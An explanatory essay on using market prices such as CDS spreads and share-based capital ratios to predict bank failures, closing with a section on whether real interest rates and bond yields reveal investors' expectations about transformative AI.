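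The bank would need two cushions, one of shareholders' capital and one of junior long-term debt. Its deposits, derivatives and short-term loans from other banks would rank ahead of both, and the regulator would always protect them. The trigger would be the CDS spread on the junior debt.

- If the average spread over a month rises above a threshold, such as 100 basis points, the regulator intervenes. The bank can prevent this by issuing enough new shares to bring the spread down.
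- The regulator carries out a stress test to find out whether the junior debt is at risk.
- If the debt is safe, the managers stay. To back its judgement, the regulator lends the bank a fixed amount of public money, which ranks equally with the junior debt.
- If the debt is at risk, the regulator cancels it and replaces the chief executive with a receiver, who sells the bank or raises new capital. The junior creditors receive at most 80% of what the bank owes them, and the shareholders receive nothing.

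The 20% loss addresses the problem that Bond and colleagues identified. If creditors expected a capable receiver to repay them in full, a weak bank's spread would stay low and the trigger would never operate. A guaranteed loss gives them a reason to demand more for protection as the bank gets closer to trouble.

The stress test helps prevent the regulator from taking over a healthy bank. Without the test, investors might fear that such a takeover would happen and damage the bank, and their fear would push up the spread and cause the takeover.

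Hart and Zingales suggest a layer of junior debt worth about 11% of assets. If asset volatility is 8% a year, a bank that had used up its shareholders' capital would have less than a 5% chance of exhausting the junior debt within six months. This would give a slow regulator time to act. In September 2008 the eight largest American banks had long-term debt worth 19% of their assets.

#### The test on 2007 and 2008

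Hart and Zingales tested thresholds on 12 American institutions, counting forced sales and government rescues as failures. The first table shows the average one-year spread, in basis points, during a calendar month before each failure.

| Institution | Nine months before | Six months before |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual | 430 | 957 |
| Lehman Brothers | 106 | 288 |
| Merrill Lynch | 177 | 282 |
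| AIG | 70 | 234 |
| Wachovia | 45 | 176 |
| Citigroup | 44 | 162 |
| Bear Stearns | 10 | 121 |

The second table shows when the monthly average for each survivor first crossed two possible thresholds.

| Institution | 40 basis points | 100 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 22 August 2007 | 13 November 2007 |
| Goldman Sachs | 20 August 2007 | 14 February 2008 |
| Wells Fargo | 23 November 2007 | 18 September 2008 |
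| Bank of America | 22 January 2008 | 22 September 2008 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 15 February 2008 | 29 September 2008 |

A threshold of 100 basis points flags all seven failures six months ahead. Before Lehman's bankruptcy, it flags only two of the five survivors, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. A threshold of 40 basis points flags all five survivors by mid-February 2008, which Hart and Zingales consider too many false alarms.

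The ranking was also informative early on. In mid-August 2007, Bear Stearns, Washington Mutual, Lehman, Morgan Stanley and AIG had the five highest spreads. All but Morgan Stanley were among the first five to fail.

The case of Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, best supports the proposal. Its spread averaged 957 basis points in March 2008, but regulators did not take it over until 25 September. Hart and Zingales write that by March the market-implied chance of default within a year was 30%. That figure assumes a recovery rate of about 60%; at the usual 40%, it would be about 18%. Even the lower figure would have justified a close inspection.

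The test is encouraging but weak, because Hart and Zingales chose the threshold after seeing how the same 12 institutions had fared in a single crisis. They argue that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs may not have been false alarms because both needed more capital. Their argument is plausible, but it also shows how easily one can reclassify a false alarm in hindsight.

The proposal would also change the default probability that a given spread implies. At a 40% recovery rate, a spread of 100 basis points implies a default probability of about 1.7% a year. If creditors expected to lose only the minimum 20%, the same spread would imply about 5%. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that spreads might behave differently under their rule, so a threshold based on 2008 data might be wrong from the start.

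### Objections and replies

#### Manipulation

A bank might sell protection on itself to keep its spread low, or speculators might push the spread up to force a takeover. Hart and Zingales would move swap trading to a public exchange and consider banning banks from trading swaps on their own debt. They expect such speculation to fail because a bank that passes the stress test receives public money, its spread falls, and anyone who bought protection at the high price loses money.

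Using a monthly average also helps prevent false alarms. If a bank's spread is 90 basis points on 20 of a month's 21 trading days, it must reach 300 on the remaining day to bring the average to 100. A one-day scare like Deutsche Bank's would therefore rarely set off the trigger unless the spread was already close to the threshold.

#### False triggers

Spreads also rise when investors become more averse to risk. Hart and Zingales say regulators could subtract the movement in spreads common to all banks. But they see a case for leaving it in, because investors may demand more for bearing risk when a bankruptcy would do the most damage.

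In Hart and Zingales's own test, Wells Fargo, Bank of America and JPMorgan all crossed the threshold in the two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy. The banks would have had to sell new shares during a panic or cut their lending. Hart and Zingales concede that their plan alone would not prevent a general cut in lending, and suggest varying the threshold with the state of the economy. To attract buyers for the new shares, they would guarantee that those buyers were repaid before the junior creditors if the regulator took over the bank soon afterwards.

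A false trigger does little damage if the stress test is accurate, but the supervisors' record gives reason to doubt that it would be. The SEC called Bear Stearns's capital "fine" four days before the firm's sale, and supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory until seven months before it failed. Hart and Zingales reply that a regulator would hesitate to pass a weak bank if doing so meant having to put public money into the bank. They would also tie the regulator's budget to the result. These measures would improve the regulator's incentives without giving it better information.

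#### Thin markets

A trigger needs a price that reflects many people's views. The ESRB report finds that few trades set CDS prices and that a small number of dealers account for most of those trades. It warns against relying too heavily on CDS spreads as measures of credit risk.

Hart and Zingales expect the required junior debt to create a larger market. A bank with $100 billion of assets would have at least $10 billion of it, which they think is enough for active trading, though they call for a proper study first. But a large stock of debt does not guarantee much trading in swaps, as Deutsche Bank's thin market shows. Silicon Valley Bank, with assets of $209 billion, would have needed about $23 billion of junior debt under the 11% rule, while its parent had only $3.4 billion of long-term debt. The extra debt could have absorbed losses, and that protection might have been worth more than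 the price signal.

Zingales told American Banker that Paul Ryan, then chairman of the House Budget Committee, was "a big fan of the proposal" (*A Shot at Redemption for Credit-Default Swaps*), but it did not become law.

### Other market-based triggers

Share prices come from a much more active market, but Hart and Zingales reject them as a trigger because limited liability can keep a risky bank's share price up even when default is likely. The interest rate on short-term debt may rise only when the bank has to renew the debt. By then the bank may have promised its lenders everything it owns, leaving nothing to attract new shareholders.

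Contingent convertible bonds turn into shares when a bank gets into trouble, which reduces its debts without a bankruptcy. In some proposals, they convert when the average market value of the bank's shares over a period falls too low relative to its assets. This creates another possible feedback loop. If conversion would dilute existing shareholders, fear of it can push the share price down and trigger it. Managers might also talk the share price down to trigger conversion and reduce the bank's debts cheaply.

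A trigger based on the published capital ratio avoids both problems but may never be reached. Lloyds, a British bank, issued bonds that would convert if its ratio fell below 5%, and Hart and Zingales note that they would not have converted even at the peak of the crisis. Credit Suisse's group capital ratio was still close to 14% on the weekend of its rescue.

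## How often the signals were right across hundreds of banks

Hart and Zingales's 12 institutions are too few to show how often a signal raises a false alarm. Kerry's staff paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) covers 229 listed banks in advanced and large emerging economies. Sixteen failed in the global financial crisis and another 15 between 2011 and 2017. A bank counts as failed if it went bankrupt, the state bailed it out or nationalised it, or a stronger bank took it over with government backing.

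### Eight measures compared

Kerry tested four measures from banks' accounts and four from markets. Two of the market measures, the market capitalization ratio and the market-adjusted capital ratio, use the value of a bank's shares. The market-adjusted ratio starts with the shareholders' equity in the accounts (book value) and scales it down if the shares trade below that value. It is not scaled up if they trade above it, so a share boom cannot make a bank look safer than its accounts do. A bank with equity of 5% of its assets scores 5% if its shares trade at or above book value, and 3% if they trade at 60% of it.

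Each threshold has a true positive rate, the share of failing banks it flags in the two years before they fail, and a false positive rate, the share of surviving banks it flags. A threshold that catches more failures usually also flags more survivors. Plotting one rate against the other for all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the signal separates failing banks from survivors. The AUC is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failing bank looks worse on the signal than a randomly chosen survivor.

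| Measure | AUC, 2001–2009 |
|---|---|
| CDS spread | 0.87 |
| Market capitalization ratio | 0.87 |
| Market-adjusted capital ratio | 0.82 |
| Share volatility implied by options | 0.73 |
| Leverage ratio (equity divided by assets) | 0.69 |
| Deposits divided by loans | 0.63 |
| Asset growth | 0.61 |
| Tier 1 capital ratio | 0.58 |

The tie at the top is not quite a like-for-like comparison, because only about 60 of the banks had CDS spreads.

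The Tier 1 ratio, which regulators relied on before the crisis, predicted failure little better than chance. Kerry was following up *Capital Discipline* (2011), a speech by the Bank of England's Andrew Haldane. According to Kerry, Haldane found the Tier 1 ratio "no better than a coin toss" at predicting failure, while share-based ratios gave clear signals well over a year before the crisis.

One weakness of the Tier 1 ratio is that banks have a lot of freedom in calculating the risk weights. Kerry cites an exercise in which the Basel Committee, the international body that sets bank capital standards, gave 32 banks the same hypothetical portfolio. Their risk weights differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio by two percentage points in either direction. In September 2007 the gap between the typical survivor and the typical failing bank was only one point, as the table of medians shows.

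| Median | Survivors, Sept 2007 | Failing banks, Sept 2007 | Survivors, June 2008 | Failing banks, June 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital ratio | 8.7% | 7.7% | 9.0% | 7.7% |
| Leverage ratio | 4.8% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| Market capitalization ratio | 11.8% | 5.6% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| CDS spread (basis points) | 30 | 59 | 101 | 162 |

The typical failing bank's CDS spread was about twice the typical survivor's in September 2007. But by June 2008 the survivors' median had risen to 101 basis points, well above the failing banks' median nine months earlier. Any threshold low enough to catch the failing banks in 2007 would have flagged most of the survivors in 2008. Comparing banks on the same day avoids this problem.

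### The same thresholds after 2009

Kerry chose each threshold to minimise the noise-to-signal ratio (the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate) while requiring a true positive rate of at least 90%. Because the thresholds were chosen to fit the crisis, their performance from 2010 to 2017, when Kerry left them unchanged, is the better test.

| Signal | True positives, 2001–09 | False positives, 2001–09 | True positives, 2010–17 | False positives, 2010–17 |
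|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market capitalization ratio below 1.5% | 92% | 15% | 100% | 19% |
| Market-adjusted capital ratio below 1.25% | 92% | 19% | 100% | 18% |
| CDS spread above 350 basis points | 100% | 25% | 100% | 62% |

Both share-based ratios performed about as well as before. The CDS threshold still caught every failure but also flagged most of the survivors, probably because spreads had risen at sound and weak banks alike. Governments had become more willing to impose losses on creditors, and the euro area's debt crisis had raised doubts about whether some states could afford to rescue their banks. Even the average spread for the six biggest American banks was above the threshold in November 2011.

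Before 2010, the two share-based ratios together had an AUC of 0.94, higher than either alone. But in the later period, flagging a bank when either ratio was low produced slightly more false alarms than using one ratio alone.

The later test is less demanding than it looks, because all 15 failures were in the euro area, which had only 50 of the 229 banks. A rule that flagged every euro-area bank and no others would have caught all 15 and wrongly flagged about 16% of the survivors, slightly fewer than the market capitalization ratio did. Nobody could have been sure of that rule in 2009, but the comparison shows that a signal could score well just by identifying the troubled region, without distinguishing its weak banks from its sound ones.

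#### How much warning the ratios gave

The two share-based ratios gave an average warning of about four months. Individual warnings ranged from less than a month to three years, and most were six months or less. Kerry considers this too short to change the capital rules of a whole banking system but long enough for the authorities to notice that risks are growing.

The low thresholds help explain the short warnings. In June 2008 the typical failing bank's market capitalization ratio was 2.1%, still above the 1.5% threshold. The 5% threshold associated with Haldane would have flagged the typical failing bank by December 2007, when the median was 3.9%. It would also have flagged many more survivors, whose median was approaching 6.9%.

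### What a flag means when failures are rare

A true positive rate of 92% does not mean that a flagged bank has a 92% chance of failing. That chance also depends on how many banks fail in total, known as the base rate. If b is the share of all banks that fail, p the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flagged banks that fail = (p × b) / (p × b + f × (1 − b)).

The table applies the formula to 229 banks, using the market capitalization ratio's rates of 92% and 15%.

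| Banks that fail | Failing banks flagged | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 33.6 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 34.2 | 2.6% |

About a third of the flagged banks fail in a crisis as bad as that of 2007–2009, but fewer than 3% do when only one bank fails, even though the signal is equally accurate in both cases.

The calculation is simpler with odds. A flag multiplies a bank's odds of failure by p/f, which is about 6 for the market capitalization ratio. For the CDS threshold, the multiplier was 4 before 2010 and only 1.6 afterwards, so a CDS flag in the later period was weak evidence that a bank would fail.

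The absence of a flag is more informative. Even with 16 failures, only about one of the roughly 182 unflagged banks fails, or 0.7%.

The last row of the table may be too pessimistic, because it assumes as many false alarms in a calm year as Kerry counted over a period that included a severe crisis. Even if the false positive rate dropped to 5% in calm years, only about 7% of the flagged banks would fail in the one-failure case.

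The usefulness of such a signal depends on what its user does next. A supervisor can inspect 35 banks to find the one in danger, but a newspaper that printed all 35 names would be wrong about 34 of them, and some of those banks' depositors might withdraw their money.

### American bank failures

*Predicting Bank Failures Using a Market-based Measure of Capital* (Friend and Levonian, 2013) covers 902 listed American bank holding companies between 1996 and 2012. Regulators closed banks belonging to 55 of them. The sample has more failures than Kerry's and includes many much smaller companies.

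To calculate their market capital ratio, Friend and Levonian used Merton's model to estimate the value of a bank's assets from its share price and volatility. They then subtracted the debts shown in the accounts and divided the result by the estimated assets. A ratio below zero suggests that investors consider the bank insolvent. They compared this signal with the official one, a capital ratio low enough for American rules to class the bank as undercapitalised. The table's percentages of flagged companies that failed are calculated from their counts.

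| | Market capital ratio below zero | Undercapitalised under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies flagged | 180 | 89 |
| Failures flagged, out of 55 | 50 (91%) | 43 (78%) |
| Survivors flagged, out of 847 | 130 (15%) | 46 (5%) |
| Flagged companies that failed | 28% | 48% |
| Average warning | 73 weeks | 39 weeks |

The market signal's rates are almost identical to those of Kerry's market capitalization ratio. It caught more failures than the official signal and gave much earlier warning, but it was wrong more often. Among the 43 failures that both signals caught, the market signal came 32 weeks earlier on average. In practice the gap would be larger, because share prices are available at once, while banks' financial accounts come out weeks after the quarter ends.

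The choice of threshold affects both accuracy and warning time. The market capital ratio was most strongly correlated with failure at a threshold of −2.3%, where it missed fewer failures and raised fewer false alarms than the official signal. But at that threshold its average warning fell to about 32 weeks, slightly less than the official signal gave. Investors' early doubts about a bank were often wrong, and waiting until those doubts were severe eliminated the ratio's advantage in warning time.

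The Texas ratio, another measure from the accounts, compares a bank's troubled loans with the resources it has to absorb losses. It flagged 82% of the failures with fewer false alarms than the market signal, but its warnings came 18 weeks later on average.

Regulatory ratios look far better here than in Kerry's study, probably because the banks failed in different ways. American supervisors use these ratios to decide when to act against a small bank, so a low ratio partly predicts the supervisors' own decision. The large banks in Kerry's sample often ran out of cash or needed a rescue while their published capital was still adequate. Royal Bank of Scotland, for example, had the highest Tier 1 ratio of the five large British banks four months before its bailout.

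#### False alarms in the crisis

The market signal's false alarms were concentrated in the worst months. In every quarter except two, it flagged under 5% of the companies that survived. The figure rose to nearly 8% at the end of 2008 and nearly 14% in early 2009. Among companies with more than $10 billion in assets, it reached almost 25%.

Friend and Levonian suggest that turmoil may have made share prices less informative, or that public support may have saved large banks that would otherwise have failed. Public support would explain why the rate was so much higher for large banks, but the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

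They also argue that a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed failure, because it leads only to extra scrutiny. This is true if the supervisor keeps the alarm confidential, but a public alarm can raise a bank's borrowing costs or start a run.

### Why shares and debt react at different times

The signals differ partly because shareholders absorb nearly all of a sound bank's losses, so creditors have little reason to react until default is close.

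The next table applies Merton's formula to a bank that owes 100 in one year, with an asset volatility of 4% and an interest rate of 2%. The bank's condition worsens with each row.

| Value of assets | Distance to default | Value of shares | Credit spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110.6 | 3 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| 106.3 | 2 | 8.3 | 3 |
| 102.1 | 1 | 4.4 | 33 |
| 98.1 | 0 | 1.6 | 157 |

The shares lose a third of their value between the first and second rows, while the spread rises by only 3 basis points. The spread then rises by more than 120 basis points between the last two rows. Someone watching only the spread would see almost no change until the bank was close to default.

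European banks from 1991 to 2001 broadly followed this pattern. None formally went bankrupt, so the event to predict was a cut in Fitch's stand-alone rating of a bank, which ignores any state support, to a grade that indicates serious concern. Eleven of the 32 banks downgraded this way later received public money, and another eight went through a major restructuring.

For these banks, distance to default gave useful warning 6 to 18 months before the downgrade but predicted poorly in the last few months. Spreads on subordinated bonds had predictive value only near the downgrade. Using the two together reduced the number of missed cases. Distance to default may have predicted poorly in the last few months partly because the volatility estimate was a six-month average, which responds slowly to sudden trouble. This weakness does not follow from Merton's formula.

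Expected state support also weakened the bond signal. Spreads were good predictors only for smaller banks, which investors did not expect the state to save. Distance to default worked about equally well with or without likely support, which is consistent with rescues mainly protecting creditors. A supervisor of very large banks therefore has more reason to watch share prices than bond spreads.

#### Thirty-nine defaults

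In *The timeliness of CDS spread changes in predicting corporate default, 2004-2008*, Gottschalk and Walker examined 39 defaults by companies that Moody's rated, 12 of which were financial firms. They compared each company's CDS spread with that of a similar company that had not defaulted, then checked when the difference had grown by more than ordinary variation could explain.

When each firm's earlier trend was also taken into account, the increase became significant only 22 to 25 days before default. Over the last six months, the defaulting firms' spreads rose by an average of 1,643 basis points more than those of their matches. About half of that rise came in the final 30 days.

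Financial firms' spreads moved earlier. In the six-month test, their rise was significant from 95 days before default, except for about ten days around the 60-day mark. But every financial firm in the sample defaulted in 2008, so a general fear of financial companies could explain part of the rise. The spreads of firms that defaulted before the crisis did not rise significantly, and in the six-month test they fell relative to the matched companies. This may be because the CDS market was less developed then.

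The study measures how early spreads moved at firms that defaulted. It does not count how many other firms had equally large increases and survived, so it cannot give a false positive rate. Gottschalk and Walker cite a result from Batterman and Sonola that comes closer. In a sample of 17 American defaults, about half the companies had a spread higher than 99% of all others during the nine months before default.

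### Warnings about the whole system

A signal that flags too many individual banks may still be informative about the banking system. Kerry added up the assets of all flagged banks each month. With the market-adjusted capital ratio as the signal, the total began to rise in 2007 and peaked at around half of the assets in the sample. Far fewer banks failed than were flagged, but governments and central banks gave enormous support, and Ben Bernanke later testified that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions had failed or been at risk of failing by September 2008.

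The IMF's *Press Points for Chapter 3* (2009) summarises an earlier test of indicators for the whole system. Among the measures from banks' accounts, leverage and return on assets best distinguished the institutions that got into trouble. The institutions that later needed help had earned higher returns on their assets than the others. The ratio of capital to assets and the share of bad loans had no predictive power.

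The IMF also tested market measures of the risk that several institutions would get into trouble at once, and these gave some advance warning. Another technique sorted periods into low, medium and high volatility, using inputs including the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for American shares. The high-volatility periods were meant to correspond to systemic crises.

Some indicators showed rising pressure as early as February 2007, more than a year before the sale of Bear Stearns. But the IMF concluded that the market data gave relatively little warning overall and that some systemic events may become visible only as they happen. It therefore advised governments to prepare crisis plans that they could carry out quickly.

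### How far to trust the success rates

All these rates are based on few failures. Kerry's true positive rate of 92% fits 12 out of 13 failed banks, but not 14 out of 16 (88%) or 15 out of 16 (94%), so some of the 16 failed banks probably lacked data. With 12 out of 13, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to nearly 100%. For Friend and Levonian's 50 out of 55, the range is about 80% to 96%.

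Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if each failure were independent. Banks that fail in the same crisis often hold similar assets and depend on the same lenders. The studies cover dozens of failures but only two or three crises, all of which began with losses on loans or government debt. The success rates may not apply to a bank that fails for another reason, such as a loss of its clients' confidence.

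Choosing a threshold in hindsight also makes a signal look more accurate than it is, as the later performance of Kerry's CDS threshold shows. Friend and Levonian's result at a threshold of zero is more trustworthy than their result at −2.3%, because zero marks the point of insolvency, whereas they found −2.3% by searching the same data they tested it on.

Kerry counts a bailed-out bank as a failure, while Friend and Levonian count only closures, so the two studies' false positive rates measure different things even where the numbers match.

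Most banks that fail have no market signal. American regulators closed about 500 banks between 1996 and early 2012, and only 69 of them belonged to the listed companies that Friend and Levonian studied. Swap data are even scarcer. Of the 233 defaults that Gottschalk and Walker began with, only 39 had usable CDS spreads.

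## Interest rates as an indicator of AI risk

A credit default swap works because people are still there to pay and collect after a bank fails. Nobody could collect on insurance against human extinction, which some researchers fear advanced AI could cause. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore proposed looking for signs of this risk in long-term interest rates. They first published the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 and later turned it into an academic paper, most recently updated in June 2026.

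The argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, through economic growth or a risk to human survival. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years, or dead by then, have little reason to save now. If either belief spreads, people save less and want to borrow more, so interest rates rise.

The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is the stated interest rate minus expected inflation. Investors can read it from the yields on government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, such as TIPS in the United States.

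### The formula

Someone who lends money for a year gives up spending now for spending later. The interest has to make up for the lender's impatience and for the chance that the lender will not be alive to collect. It also has to make up for growth, because an extra dollar means less to a richer person. Economists measure this last effect with a number for aversion to uneven consumption. If the number is 2, a 1% rise in a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 2% less to that person. Adding the three parts gives

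real rate = impatience + yearly extinction probability + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth).

The probability of extinction affects interest rates in the same way that the hazard rate affects the yield on a bond with no recovery. The table uses an impatience of 1% and an aversion of 2.

| What investors expect | Impatience | Extinction | Aversion × growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
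| 1% growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| 1% growth, 3% yearly extinction risk | 1% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| 2.5% growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 5% | 6% |

A yearly extinction risk of 3% and an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth would each raise the interest rate by 3 percentage points. The 6% rate alone therefore does not show whether investors fear extinction or expect faster growth.

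#### How large the signal would be

Chow and colleagues use 30% yearly growth as their example of an AI boom. If people discount the future by 1% a year and their aversion to uneven consumption over time has a coefficient of 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%.

The signal is much weaker if investors are unsure. Suppose they see a 50% chance that the economy will grow 30% a year in the last ten of the next 30 years, and expect growth of 2% a year otherwise. A 30-year bond would be almost worthless to them if the boom happened but would keep its usual value if it didn't, so its price would fall by a little under half. Because that drop is spread over 30 years, the yield rises only from 3% to 5.1%. A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years would halve the price and raise the yield to 5.3%.

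A smaller risk would be hard to detect in interest rates. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. If investors saw the same 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, the 30-year real yield would rise by only about 0.35 percentage points.

#### Why not share prices

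Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future dividends but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. In a simple model that ignores risk, a share is worth its dividend divided by the difference between the real interest rate and the growth rate. In the table's three rows, share prices are 50, 20 and about 29 times the dividend, so shares fall in the boom as well as in the disaster. Chow and colleagues add that the company that develops transformative AI may not be listed, and that a government might take its profits.

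### The evidence from many countries

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested whether higher growth expectations go with higher real interest rates. They used surveys in which professional forecasters in 89 countries predicted growth and inflation over the next ten years. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 points, with an average of 0.53 across their estimates.

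The direction was consistent, but growth expectations accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in real rate changes. The average effect of 0.53 is also near the low end of the theoretical range, since economists usually assume an aversion between 0.5 and 5.

Chow and colleagues used credit default swaps (CDS) to remove default risk from bond yields. They converted each country's CDS spread into a yearly default probability, assuming a 60% recovery rate, and subtracted that whole probability from the yield. This removes too much, because lenders expect to get most of their money back after a default. A spread of 100 basis points implies a yearly default probability of about 2.5%, but default risk raises the yield by only about one percentage point. The results stayed significant and in the same direction when they subtracted the spread itself.

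They also compared inflation-linked yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields came before faster growth. But the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so the chart contains fewer independent cases than it appears to.

The claims became stronger over time. The 2023 paper left unfinished its causal test based on patent announcements. The abstract of the December 2024 version, reproduced in Climateer Invest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) notes that several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, and that these studies used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation.

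There is almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less if they expect to die sooner, but they do not show how much the interest rate would rise if everyone faced the same risk at once.

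### Two readings of low rates

The American 30-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations for such low rates.

- Investors are right, and transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years.
- Investors are wrong, and long-term bonds are far too expensive. Anyone who knows better can borrow cheaply or bet that real rates will rise.

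They argued that the first explanation is a reasonable starting point because bond markets usually combine information well. In their view, prices clearly ruled out transformative AI within ten years. They estimated that, if the second explanation is right, the mispricing in US government bonds alone was worth at least $1 trillion.

In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

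#### What else moves real yields

Even a clear rise in real yields would have to be checked against causes other than AI. Real yields rose by more than 1.6 percentage points between March and December 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November, so AI can explain little of that rise.

Real interest rates also respond to forces that act over decades. Silicon Continent's *r without g* describes research finding that ageing, inequality and slower growth raised demand for assets in the United States by 415% of GDP between 1950 and 2024, while supply grew by only 31% of GDP. Real rates fell a long way as savers competed for too few assets.

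AI could reverse that even if no one expected a transformation. Companies that borrow to build data centres add to the supply of bonds, as does a government that borrows more, and either would push real yields up.

### Objections to the argument

#### Saving as a precaution

The simple formula assumes that investors know how fast the economy will grow. If they are unsure, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate. When growth follows a normal distribution, the full formula subtracts

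½ × aversion² × variance of growth.

With risk aversion of 2 and a standard deviation of growth of 10 percentage points, uncertainty lowers the real rate by ½ × 4 × 0.01, or 2 points, which cancels the effect of one extra point of expected growth. Chow and colleagues accept that AI could lower real rates if it made the future uncertain enough.

Extinction risk raises the real interest rate, but the risk of a catastrophe with survivors probably lowers it, because people who fear losing a job to AI or living through an AI-assisted war have a good reason to save. The two effects could cancel out.

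#### Who holds the wealth

If only a small group of investors expects to get rich from AI, everyone else may keep saving. In their original post, Chow and colleagues replied that asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of investors, so the newly rich's desire to spend early would outweigh everyone else's saving. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

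Caleb Maresca of New York University has since built a model in which the objection holds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his abstract. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. The disagreement is therefore about who buys the marginal government bond. The cross-country data cannot settle it because none of those countries has been through a change of this kind.

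#### Growth that does not satisfy

The formula also assumes that people value extra money less as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI creates desirable new products, such as treatments that extend life, people may value extra money as much in the future as they do now. The same is true if they mainly care about keeping up with their neighbours.

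Chow and colleagues agree that a boom would not raise real rates in these cases, but point out that extinction risk still would. If this objection is right, a high real rate is a better sign of extinction risk, because a boom is no longer a competing explanation.

#### The limits on betting against the bond

Bonds may stay mispriced because it is hard to profit from spotting the error. Suppose a trader shorts a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at maturity. If its yield rises from 1.6% to 4.6%, its price falls by about 59% and the trader makes a large profit. But the yield has to rise before transformative AI arrives, because the trader cannot enjoy the profit if AI causes extinction and needs it least if AI causes a boom.

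The trade therefore pays off only if other investors change their minds in time. A trader who is convinced that AI is close but expects others to stay unconcerned until the end has no reason to sell bonds, so the yield stays low.

Borrowing to spend now avoids this problem, because the benefit comes at once. But few people can borrow for 30 years at the rate a government pays, and those who can must keep up the payments. These limits weaken the first reading of low rates, because investors could have private fears that hardly affect the price, though the limits don't show that investors do have them.

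### Bond yields around the release of AI models

Too many things affect the level of real yields to isolate the effect of AI. Andrews and Farboodi looked instead at how yields changed when AI news came out. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

US government bond yields fell around these release dates. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 10 basis points from the level 30 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower about 30 trading days after it. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had already tried some of the models.

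Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to separate good news from disappointments. They counted a release as a sign of faster progress if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved to an earlier date in the weeks around it. Seventeen releases met this test, and 13 pointed to slower progress. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. The change in yields around the other 13 was small enough to be chance.

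#### Testing for chance

Many other things move bond yields, and the windows around the releases overlap because 16 of the 30 came in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi estimated the separate effect of each day before and after a release, then used three tests to see whether the total of these effects was unusual.

- **Random dates.** They drew 5,000 sets of imaginary release dates, with the right number in each year, and counted how often these produced a change as extreme as the real one.
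- **Shifted yields.** They kept the release dates fixed and moved the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This allows for the possibility that one laboratory's release prompts another's.
- **Matching ranks.** They checked whether the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast most also moved yields most.

The table gives the probability, adjusted for the number of bonds tested, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI releases had no effect.

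| | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| All releases, shifted yields | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Faster progress, random dates | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Faster progress, shifted yields | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Matching ranks | 0.003 | 0.44 |

The evidence that yields fall is fairly good for the shorter window and for releases that suggested faster progress, but the evidence that they stay low for six weeks is much weaker. In the shorter window, the ten-year TIPS yield and the Metaculus forecast had a rank correlation of 0.61, so the more forecasters brought forward their predicted date for general AI, the more yields tended to fall.

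Other news could interfere with the results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Leaving out any single date made little difference to the results, but leaving out certain pairs or groups of three made them statistically insignificant. The falls around releases that suggested faster progress remained significant at long maturities when Andrews and Farboodi drew their imaginary dates from the days of central bank meetings, inflation reports or government bond auctions.

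### What the fall in yields could mean

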